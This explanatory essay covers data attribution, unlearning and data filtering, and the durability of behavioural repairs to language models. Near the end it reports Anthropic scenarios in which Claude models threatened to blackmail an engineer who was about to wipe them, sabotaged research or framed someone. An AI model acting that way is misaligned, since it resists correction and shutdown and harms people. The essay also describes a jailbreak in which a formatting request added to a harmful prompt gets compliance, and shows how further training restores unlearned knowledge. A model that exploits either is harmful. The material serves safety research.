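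Methods for tracing a model's output to its training data often disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. Methods agreed moderately about which training examples mattered if they were of the same type, and little otherwise. A method's ranking of examples is therefore a hypothesis until someone tests it by changing the data and retraining the model.

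### Formatting requests in OLMo 2

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) retrained the model they studied, the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Before preference training, the model refused nearly all of a set of harmful requests. Afterwards, it still refused them when users asked plainly, but it complied about 7% of the time when users added a harmless formatting request, such as a limit of 50 words. The 32-billion-weight version complied 25% of the time. Ordinary safety tests would miss this because they seldom include formatting requests.

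The researchers found this fault without looking for it. They took real user prompts, recorded how the model's responses had changed during preference training, and grouped those changes with the training pairs that pushed the model in the same direction. Some groups reflected innocuous changes, such as using about six times as much bold type. Another group contained harmful requests that came with detailed instructions, along with training pairs in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused.

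Those pairs came from automated labelling. For each prompt, the developers of OLMo 2 collected responses from a pool of 20 models and had GPT-4o grade them. The highest-graded response became the preferred one, and another picked at random from the rest became the rejected one. If one model complied with a harmful request and the others refused, GPT-4o could give the compliant response the top grade, probably because it did what the prompt asked. In one pair, a user asks for a medieval insult for somebody called Tobi. The preferred response supplies one and the rejected response declines. Many thousands of such pairs can unintentionally teach a model to comply with harmful requests.

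Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,341 pairs as follows:

1. They found 150 prompts to which the model responded harmfully only after preference training and only with a formatting request.
2. They fed a harmful and a harmless response to each prompt into the checkpoint from before preference training and subtracted the average activations. The mean of the 150 differences gave a direction *b* for the behaviour.
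3. They did the same for every training pair, subtracting the rejected response from the preferred one, which gave a direction *d*.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\frac{b \cdot d}{\lVert b \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 if the pair pushes the model exactly towards the behaviour, 0 if the pair is unrelated to the behaviour and −1 if it pushes the model the opposite way. To check the direction, the researchers added a multiple of *b* to the activations of the earlier checkpoint. The checkpoint then complied with 29% of the harmful requests that included formatting, up from none.

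They then deleted the top-ranked pairs, or swapped their labels so that the refusal became the preferred response, and repeated the preference training. The table gives the share of responses that were harmful, based on 100 responses to each of 120 prompts. With the data unchanged, the share was 7.63%.

| How they chose the pairs | 3,000 deleted | 12,000 deleted | 30,000 deleted | 30,000 swapped | Cost of ranking |
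|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% | $30 |
| Gradient similarity | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% | $320 |
| A model as judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% | $500 |
| At random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% | None |

Deleting 30,000 pairs chosen by the activation ranking, or 8% of the data, reduced the behaviour by about 63%, and swapping their labels instead reduced it by 78%. The judge and the gradients worked better for the smallest deletions. The costs exclude retraining and the work of finding the 150 prompts.

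Swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate, to 4.96%, so nearly half of the improvement might not have depended on which pairs were swapped. Swapping also reduced the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 72.5% to about 68%, however the researchers chose the pairs, while deletion left the score roughly unchanged. A developer who wants to preserve the model's other abilities would probably choose deletion.

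Random deletion gave results between 6.67% and 8.18%, which roughly shows how much chance affects a single retraining. The difference between 2.86% and 3.61% could easily be luck, so we can't tell from the table which ranking method is best. But most of the targeted deletions cut the behaviour by half or more, which random deletion never did, so the pairs near the top of the rankings almost certainly helped cause the behaviour.

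Xiao and Aranguri achieved the largest reduction with a cruder correction. They identified the source models whose responses appeared unusually often among the top-ranked pairs, then removed every pair that involved the four worst. In the best case the rate fell by 85%, to 1.17%, with no loss in mathematics. The correction discarded at least 92,000 pairs, about a quarter of the data, so the reduction is not a good measure of how precise the ranking was. The result suggests that a developer can sometimes correct a fault by removing all pairs that involve a bad source model, without identifying each bad pair.

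### Deleting examples or rewriting them

Deleting data worked in OLMo 2 because the fault came from a recognisable kind of mislabelled pair. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had much less success using deletion to remove ordinary behaviours. They fine-tuned a base version of Olmo 3 on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of a question and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples in several ways, deleted the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model.

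For every behaviour except refusal, deleting selected examples rarely worked better than deleting examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples used the word "valid" together with a word like "feeling", so deleting 10% of the data should have been more than enough to remove the model's habit of combining them. Most of the behaviours appeared even when Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems.

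The ranking methods did have some use. In a separate check, Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations, and it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. They then deleted half of the data. When they used a model to select what to delete, the selection included 97% of the bad examples, and the harmful answers disappeared. Using an approximate influence function reduced the rate only to 12.2%, barely better than the 13.9% from random deletion.

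Rosser and Lee's best guess is that the base model had already learned most of the seven behaviours, because the last phase of its training included instructions and worked reasoning. Fine-tuning on almost any data would then make it act like an assistant and show those behaviours. If so, a developer who searches only the fine-tuning data is searching the wrong stage of training. But their experiment only roughly approximated real fine-tuning. It used 1% of the data and trained only a small set of added weights, and the resulting model gave a usable answer about half the time, compared with 98% for the released one. Some of the failures may be due to this reduced setup.

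Another possibility is that the rankings find useful examples but deletion is a poor way to use them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights. They wanted more of the models' responses to acknowledge when a question has no known answer. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, then either deleted them, doubled their weight in training or rewrote their responses, and retrained with the data in the same order each time.

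Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, some in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses worked in both directions, making models admit ignorance more often when the new responses did so and less often when the new responses gave confident answers. Rewriting the examples ranked as influential also had a larger effect than rewriting random ones, so the ranking was useful.

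A repeat of the experiment tested refusals in OLMo 2. With the original data, the model's safety score on one set of harmful requests was 79.2%. Deleting the examples ranked as causes of weak refusals gave 78.4%, and rewriting random examples gave 79.5%. Rewriting the examples ranked as causes so that they became refusals raised the safety score to 83.1%, but lowered the score on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous from 51.6% to 36.8%. Rewriting the examples at the opposite end of the ranking raised the safety score to 88.0% and lowered the score on harmless requests to 25.2%.

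Rewriting may be the more useful correction for a developer who only wants a better model. But an improvement after rewriting doesn't show that the original examples caused the error, because the rewritten examples also teach the model something new. If a developer rewrote 1,000 medical conversations to include correct doses for children, the model would probably improve even if the old conversations had been harmless.

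### Tracing a concept

Researchers using influence functions often measure a behaviour by the probability of one particular response. The top-ranked training examples may then resemble that response in vocabulary without sharing its fault. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that advised a user on violent revenge and mentioned identity checks and privacy law in passing. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training material about legal terms and tax relief.

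Kowal and colleagues instead measured how strongly the response activated a concept inside the model, such as "evil". In the formula, *f* becomes **v** · *a*(*x*), where *a*(*x*) is the model's activation on the response and **v** is a direction that represents the concept. With this change, the top-ranked material was about oppression, criminality and conspiracy theories. When they deleted examples and retrained the model, this method beat ordinary influence functions on all four of their artificial datasets.

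It is no faster, taking 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples. Kowal and colleagues show that replacing the Hessian and some other terms with the simplest possible table reduces the formula to roughly the activation comparison that Xiao and Aranguri used. The crudest version, which takes 57 seconds, measures how far each example's activation points along **v**. It worked well when the training examples resembled the test questions but sometimes failed completely when they didn't, for instance when training on mistakes in school mathematics had made a model more malicious in general.

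The crude version of the method did best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, which raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the method rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The evil scores were all low, so the result is stronger evidence that the model needed few conversations than that the method can remove a serious fault.

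Concepts may also help researchers search pre-training data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied why fine-tuning on a narrow bad task can make a model harmful in unrelated areas. They searched one million web documents and linked the internal features involved to stories about villains and domination. Such stories may contribute to the harmful behavior, but finding documents that activate a feature doesn't show that removing them would have prevented the behavior.

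### When the model writes its own examples

In reinforcement learning, the training examples are the model's own responses, and attribution seems to be much less reliable. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour with a known cause in a model with 1.5 billion weights. Early in training, the model received extra reward for some of the responses in which it used the nonsense word "QZXBT". Afterwards it often produced that word when a prompt contained another nonsense word, "frobnitz". In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded responses and retraining had weakened the behaviour in all three runs, while removing random responses had no effect, so the behaviour had a real cause in the training data.

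In Nautiyal's tests, gradient methods mostly found the responses the model was learning from. Reinforcement learning changes the weights only when the responses in a group receive different scores, and the extra reward created such differences. The methods picked out the rewarded responses at more than four times the rate of chance, but ranking responses by the size of their gradients, with no information about the behaviour, did as well or better in two of three runs. Among the responses the model was learning from, none of the methods picked out the rewarded ones noticeably better than chance.

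Nautiyal then scored individual responses, controlling for the probability the model assigned to each one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the main gradient method scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 in the three runs, so someone who did only one run could have reported either success or failure. With a new sample of responses from the second model, the method's score fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which chance could explain.

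The only consistent result was that the gradient from the nonsense word itself pointed in the expected direction in all three runs. In a whole response, the gradients from the other words obscured it. Looking at single tokens may not help with a fault like flattery, which has no single word that marks it. The experiment is also small, and Nautiyal, an independent researcher, doesn't claim that the results hold for larger models or other training algorithms.

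For now, a developer may learn more by examining the reward signal, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

### Closed data, diffuse causes and missing examples

Almost all of this evidence comes from small models, and much of it from the Olmo family. Xiao and Aranguri say that no other recent, competitive open model comes with the data and checkpoints that such experiments require. Without these, outsiders can't trace faults in commercial models or check a company's claim to have traced one. The companies have their own data, so they don't face this obstacle.

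Better access wouldn't make an error traceable if its cause is spread across many training examples. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked Olmo 3 factual questions that it could answer and then told it, in 11 different ways, that it was wrong. The version with 7 billion weights abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

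The preference data contained no clear examples of the error. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the user's correction had some merit. Deleting up to 60,000 pairs with a method like Xiao and Aranguri's had little effect.

Blank and colleagues nevertheless found the cause. In about half of the pairs, a large model had written the preferred response and a much smaller model the rejected one. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. A model trained on those pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when Blank and colleagues swapped all the preferred and rejected labels. They also trained 15 models on pairs from different combinations of source models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two source models' rates of giving in accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in how often the trained models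 gave in.

Each pair seems to have slightly reflected the difference between the two source models. A developer can't correct that by deleting bad pairs, because no pair is bad enough to stand out, and swapping every label would presumably teach the model to prefer worse responses. But the developer can choose different source models. This fits the OLMo 2 result, where removing four suppliers worked better than removing individual pairs. Attribution may therefore be more useful for judging whole sources of data than single examples.

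Attribution can't find examples that are missing from the training data, such as calculations of a child's dose by body weight. It will still rank other examples highest, perhaps correct adult doses, and a developer who trusted the ranking would delete useful data. To guard against this, the developer can compare deleting the top-ranked examples with deleting random ones. If deleting the top-ranked examples doesn't help more, the developer should suspect a gap in the data, a cause spread across many examples, or an earlier training stage, and try adding examples.

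### Experiments at larger scale

The most useful experiment would plant several faults in a large open model through its training data: a wrong fact on a few hundred web pages, a preference spread thinly over a whole dataset, and the removal of every example of one skill. Teams that didn't know which fault was which would rank the data by how likely it was to have caused each one, and say whether they had found a cause. The organisers would then train five versions of the model for each fault: one on the unchanged data, one with the top-ranked examples deleted, one with them rewritten, and two with the same changes made to an equal number of random examples. Training each version three times would show how much of the difference between them was due to chance.

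That makes 15 runs per fault. For Olmo 3 with 32 billion weights, repeating all of post-training 15 times would take about 135 days on the original cluster, or less if the runs started just before the preference stage. Faults in pre-training would be far more expensive. Fifteen complete trainings at $2.75 million each come to about $41 million, which a large company could afford but few universities could.

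Planted faults may be easier to trace than natural ones, so developers should also try the method on faults that users have reported in released models. If targeted deletion clearly worked better than random deletion on both kinds of fault, developers could reasonably begin most corrections by tracing the data, and could use the same rankings to choose what a model should unlearn. If targeted deletion worked better only on planted faults, tracing would remain useful mainly for catching mislabelled batches and bad suppliers. If rewriting random examples worked as well as rewriting the traced ones, developers could skip the tracing and write better data.

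## Whether knowledge removed from a model stays removed

A developer who knows which training data gave a model unwanted knowledge can filter out that data and train a new model, or use unlearning to remove the knowledge from the existing one. Both models may pass the same test at first, but further training can restore the knowledge much sooner in one than in the other.

Success also depends on what the developer meant to remove. If it meant only to undo the effect of particular examples, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, the standard is a model trained without them. Because training involves chance, researchers compare probabilities. For every set *R* of possible models, the repair must satisfy

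$$P(\text{retrained model in } R) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{repaired model in } R) + \delta$$

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Meeting this standard may satisfy someone who withdraws their own records, but not a developer who wants the model to know nothing about biological weapons.

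That developer needs unlearning in the stricter sense, which is judged by comparison with a model trained without any example of the subject. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that developers often can't list all the examples. Data filtering tries to produce that kind of model directly by removing the examples before training, so its success depends on how well the filter finds them.

### Filtering before training

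In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology related to biological weapons. They measured their models' knowledge using public questions about harmless facts close to the dangerous ones.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from scientific papers on the subject. It passed documents with fewer than two of these terms, which made up about 92% of the pre-training data. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then select which of the rest to remove. Running both stages on all the data added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

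The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One had unfiltered data. Another had data from which they had removed everything the keyword list flagged. For a third, they used the list alone for most of the training and added the classifier in a final phase, which had more scientific text. Guessing would score 25% on both biology tests:

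| Training data | Biology questions, all four answers shown | Biology questions, answers scored one at a time | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, with the classifier in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did better than chance when they could compare the answer choices, though this may not reflect knowledge. On the original version of the test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, but some shortcuts probably remained.

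Filtering did little harm to general ability. The higher average in the last row comes mostly from one test of guessing the final word of a passage, so it isn't good evidence that filtering helps.

The researchers then trained the models further on the material they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times as much as models repaired after training could resist. Further training on harmless text quickly undid one of those repairs, circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal representations of a subject. The same training did not improve the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

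O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many in absolute terms. Somebody who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. The researchers think good training material would be harder to get than computing power, since the public dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. They don't know how far this applies to genuinely dangerous material.

### What filtering does not prevent

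A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were easy to answer with a particular scientific summary, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included it. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the summary, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood further training together with a prompt that contained the relevant information.

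This weakness matters most when a model can search the web. But a person with the same search tool could read the documents without the model, so the model may not add much.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When Maini and colleagues kept only the text they rated safest, their model became easier to push into complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues retested models from that experiment and found the filtered one only slightly harder to corrupt by further training, and considerably easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. They hypothesise that this is because a precise scientific fact appears in few documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without knowing any particular fact. This is plausible, but the models in the two experiments also differed in size and training.

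O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing dangerous facts with false ones by mixing documents containing invented biology into the last phase of training, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The models even scored higher on some tests, perhaps because the false documents made them more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

### What further training brings back

Unlearning methods tend to fail when training continues, even if nobody intends to restore the removed knowledge. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors. They made it unlearn ten of these authors until it no longer produced their names. They then trained it on harmless data that did not contain the answers it had unlearned, and the names came back.

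This happened with all three unlearning methods tested. The one that suppressed the names soonest was also the most vulnerable, and harmless training could restore the forgotten names completely. A fast, clean result right after unlearning is therefore poor evidence of removal. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning reduced the problem, made the forgetting faster and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

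If a model recovers removed names after training on data that don't contain them, the information was still in its weights. A model that had never seen the names could not learn them from that data.

### Why filters err

A filter's precision is the share of flagged documents that contain the unwanted material, and its recall is the share of unwanted documents that it flags. Raising one usually lowers the other.

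*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives the discouraging example of a classifier with 44% precision at 98% recall, which led to the removal of over 8% of the training data. The paper cites O'Brien and colleagues, but their appendix gives those figures for their keyword list, not their trained classifier. The list alone removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents.

The 44% precision also comes from an unusual test set, which combined scientific papers and rewritten versions of them with web documents that the list had already flagged. Without the web documents, precision was 58%. O'Brien and colleagues had another model label about 75,000 flagged web documents, and by their counts it labeled only about 11% as relevant. On ordinary web text, therefore, nearly nine in ten removals may have been mistakes. The 98% recall is also uncertain for web text, because a sample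 of flagged documents includes none that the list missed.

As with graders, even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false flags when the unwanted material is rare. If a share π of documents contains it, and the filter has recall *r* and wrongly flags a share *f* of the other documents, its precision is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

If 1% of documents are unwanted, a filter with 98% recall and a 7.5% false-alarm rate removes 8.4% of all documents, and about 12% of those it removes are unwanted (its precision). These inputs are invented, but the results are close to the real ones.

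The keyword list makes such mistakes because it ignores context. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", so an article on vaccine research could easily contain two of them. A classifier that uses context can do better, but the labels it is trained on may be wrong. General tests showed little harm from the mistakes, though they would probably miss a gap in a subject as specialised as vaccine research.

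Filtering whole documents causes its own errors. If a long history of medicine contains one dangerous paragraph, the filter must either keep that paragraph or remove the whole document.

### Filtering parts of a document

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens from the training data instead. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and tried to prevent them from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. Medicine was only a stand-in for a dangerous subject, whereas a developer correcting a wrong dose wants the model to know more medicine.

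To label the tokens, they used features inside an existing model that respond to particular topics, such as health or drug research. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule could catch phrases such as "insert the catheter", in which only one word is obviously medical. They then trained a much smaller classifier, which needed less compute, on these labels and ran it over all the data.

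The researchers either let the model read the medical tokens without training it to predict them, or replaced those tokens with a blank marker. Replacement worked better. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in computation. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical examinations, with little loss in other subjects.

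Replacement also made the model more resistant to further training than unlearning did. An unlearned model needed about a thirteenth as many tokens as a replacement model of the same size to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model.

A model can be trained to refuse medical questions even when medical knowledge has been filtered from its training data. After such refusal training, the model with replaced tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing many more ordinary requests. But the model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only has to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. If so, it would be less able to treat two unfamiliar subjects differently, and the models were worse at telling neurology from infectious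 disease.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Shilov and colleagues train the model on the unwanted material but try to control where it stores what it learns. In each layer they reserve a small group of weights. When an example clearly concerns the unwanted subject, training changes only those weights. When it clearly doesn't, they switch off the reserved weights so the model learns to work without them. Uncertain examples train the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

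This method tolerates missed labels better than filtering does. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, the researchers tried to remove Spanish but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. This seems to be because once the reserved weights specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights too.

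The researchers also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The method kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, than a strict filter that deleted those subjects too. The model learned general knowledge roughly 5% more slowly. The developer gets two models from one training run and could keep the complete one for trusted users. But the models were tiny, and the researchers measured only how well they predicted text, so nobody knows yet whether the method works at commercial scale.

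### Suppressing a subject during pre-training

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with suppression. They removed the most medical fifth of the data. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. This simple form of unlearning often damages other abilities when applied to a finished model. Here, the ordinary training between suppression steps seems to have repaired most of the damage, although the model's biology performance fell somewhat.

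Their experiment and the one on Wikipedia both measured how much further training a model needed before it predicted text on the removed subject as well as an unfiltered model:

| Method | Biology, 254 million weights (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, 1.03 billion weights (Glarou and Jaggi) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens | 0.15 million, on a model that was also filtered |
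| Filtering documents | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | Not tested | 0.23 million |
| Removable weights | 92 million | Not tested |
| Suppression during pre-training | Not tested | 2.09 million |

Suppression required about 20 times as much further training as filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million weights. It also depends partly on the measure, because on medical questions the token-filtered model had caught up with the suppressed one by the end of the further training.

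However, every method failed within 2.09 million tokens of further training, only about 0.01% of what the model saw in pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues reported a much higher figure, 300 million tokens, but they used larger models and asked them questions about a narrow subject. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predicted medical text, which a model can get better at partly by picking up the style of medical papers. They also adjusted each model's further training to make it recover as fast as possible. A claim that a model resists a certain number of tokens therefore means little unless the developer says what it measured and how hard the testers tried to restore the knowledge.

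### Deciding what to forget

All these experiments began with a subject that a classifier could recognise. A publisher who wants a model to stop reproducing a song names only the song, so before any unlearning method can start, the developer has to find the passages in the training data from which the model learned it.

Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied this with 4,616 popular songs and 50 books. They counted a passage as reproducible if, given the text just before it, the model assigned the exact continuation *z* a probability of at least 0.001:

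$$p(z) = \prod_{t} p(z_t \mid \text{everything before } z_t) \ge 0.001$$

For a 20-token continuation, reaching the threshold means giving each correct token a probability of about 71% on average. After unlearning, only the requested works should fall below the threshold, and the model should still know facts about them, such as where Harry Potter sleeps at his aunt and uncle's house.

Pieces of a famous song's lyrics are scattered across many documents, so deleting the official lyrics would leave most of them in place. The researchers found exact fragments of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training collection. Across their searches, its words turned up in a computer program, a news report about a flash mob and a restaurant review. A new song can also contain older text. About a fifth of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd matched text in a collection made before its release,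 because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

Choosing the forget set with an ordinary keyword search worked poorly. Jha and colleagues tried this on six models, asking for 50 works to be suppressed in each and using the same unlearning method each time. The number of passages the models could reproduce fell by an average of 21% in the requested works and 23% in other works. The fall in the requested works ranged from 1% for a small version of Olmo 3 to 43% for a larger one.

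The researchers then gave the unlearning method the exact passages the test would use. This suppressed the requested works almost completely, but it also suppressed other works and, in some models, damaged general abilities. Finding the right text is therefore not enough, because popular songs share phrases and style that the method can't separate cleanly. Filtering before training wouldn't solve this, since a model can sometimes complete a text word for word even after a developer has removed every exact match from its training data.

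### Open weights, hosted models and a test of removal

For a model whose weights the developer will publish, the evidence favours removing dangerous knowledge before or during pre-training. Anyone can train such a model further, and this usually undoes unlearning applied after pre-training sooner than it undoes the other methods. Filtering whole documents has the best evidence at a useful scale. Filtering tokens, confining knowledge to removable weights and suppressing it during pre-training are promising but have worked only in smaller models. A developer can add circuit breaking, but should still assume that a determined person can teach the model the subject again or put the information in the prompt. If that would be catastrophic, filtering does not by itself justify publishing the weights.

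A developer that keeps the weights private can reasonably use unlearning together with output filters, provided it doesn't let users train the model and repeats its tests after every update. Leaving the knowledge in the model may even be useful, because vetted researchers may need it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that hosted services instead filter the knowledge out of the model and give only trusted users access to a database that supplies it. If the complaint is about a song, an output filter that recognises the lyrics is probably safer for now than unlearning, which also suppresses songs nobody complained about.

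None of these arrangements shows that the knowledge is gone. To test that, a developer needs a reference model trained in the same way but without the material. The developer would give both models the same further training, some harmless and some on the removed subject, and measure how quickly each improved on questions worded in different ways. If the repaired model improved much faster than the reference model, it had kept some of the knowledge. The unlearned model in the Wikipedia experiment failed badly by that standard, since it needed only 13 million tokens of further training, while the strictly filtered model needed 92 million.

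Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models took longer to learn medicine than models that had simply seen little of it, so suppression probably adds an obstacle to learning as well as removing knowledge. Slower recovery than the reference therefore would not prove that the removal was more complete.

Training a reference model costs as much as repeating pre-training, so developers will rarely do it for their largest models, but they can test a method on smaller ones first. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered and unfiltered models, so anyone who claims that their unlearning method lasts can apply it to the unfiltered model and check whether that model then relearns the removed knowledge as slowly as the filtered model learns it.

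## Whether a repair holds beyond the test that prompted it

A developer can test for one piece of knowledge fairly directly. A repair to behaviour is harder to check, because the model has to behave well in countless situations and the developer has seen it fail in only a few.

The obvious repair is to train the model on cases like the ones it failed. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on 50 wordings of the question about the 12-kilogram child. The chatbot will then answer that question correctly, but it may have learned only one number and still be unable to calculate a dose from a child's weight. The developer may have left the fault in place while losing a way to detect it, since a right answer to that question is now hardly evidence that the chatbot can do such calculations.

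A repair needs to hold beyond the test that prompted it when that test revealed only part of a wider fault, as Anthropic found with Claude. Some faults are as narrow as the test. If a jailbreak depends on one particular trick, for example, training the model to resist that trick may be all the developer wants.

### Claude and the blackmail scenarios

In 2025 Anthropic reported on how models from several companies behaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model has the goal of serving American interests and is reading a company's email. The model learns that an employee, Kyle, is about to wipe it with the approval of the company's leaders, and that he is having an affair. Models, including Claude 4 models, sometimes threatened to expose him. Other scenarios gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

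In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the misbehavior. The training meant to make Claude behave well might have rewarded the misbehavior by mistake. Training for other abilities might have caused it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pre-training. They think the gap was mostly responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, without tools. When the model was placed in a dramatic situation and given the means to act, it may have continued the story as science fiction would.

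Some of the researchers' evidence supports this. In the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, although the stories weren't about blackmail. But such stories might help whatever caused the misbehaviour. They also found that reinforcement learning made a smaller model behave better, which they count as evidence against the first two explanations. That run used only tasks designed to teach harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about the side effects of training for other abilities.

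### Good choices and good reasons

Most of the repairs were tried on Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic pre-trained this model before publishing the scenarios, so its pre-training data couldn't have included descriptions of them. The model misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across the three kinds of scenario.

The researchers first trained the model on dilemmas much like those in the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of these dilemmas and kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Training on these responses lowered the rate only to 15%.

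The researchers then generated the responses again with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and to respect established rules, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved properly in both sets of responses, but in the second it was more likely to explain why. In one example from the first set, an assistant that assesses damaged ships takes a single sentence to rule out sabotaging a rival system. In an example from the second, an assistant that could falsify performance records sets out its obligations, says that the way it is judged is unfair, and looks for a proper way to object. Training on the second set lowered the rate to about 3%.

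The third set of data looked quite different. Here the user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. A security engineer for a power grid, for instance, wants to know whether automatic defences should be allowed to act with less human approval, and the assistant discusses the risks but leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid. Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test:

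| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good choices | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good choices with reasons, about 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | 19% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Most of the improvement came from the rewriting step, in which Claude compared each response with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and revised the response to fit it better. Without this step the advice barely helped, so a developer who copied only the subject matter would probably see little benefit.

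Kutasov and colleagues trust training on advice more than training on dilemmas similar to the test, even where the scores are the same. A better score after training on similar dilemmas may come from the resemblance. The advice doesn't resemble the test, so a model that improves after training on it must have learned something that carries over to situations it wasn't trained on, and that may also carry over to untested ones. On an older, broader assessment of Claude's behaviour, the model trained on advice did better overall than those trained on the dilemmas.

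Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which had no such training. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training. But anyone relying on the blackmail test alone would have judged Sonnet 4.5 about as well behaved as the others.

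I think the argument for less similar data is right, but the advice was not wholly independent of the test. The process that produced it began with a summary of the behaviour that worried Anthropic, a willingness to take extreme action in the model's own interests. The researchers also compared many sets of data on the same few scenarios, which became less independent with each comparison.

### Teaching the constitution

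The researchers also tried changing what the model expects of an AI in general. Before ordinary chat training, they trained base models on invented articles, podcast transcripts and other documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories in which an AI behaves admirably. The best mixture lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The models learned the constitution's contents better from the documents than from the same material in chat form, perhaps because models learn most of their facts from documents.

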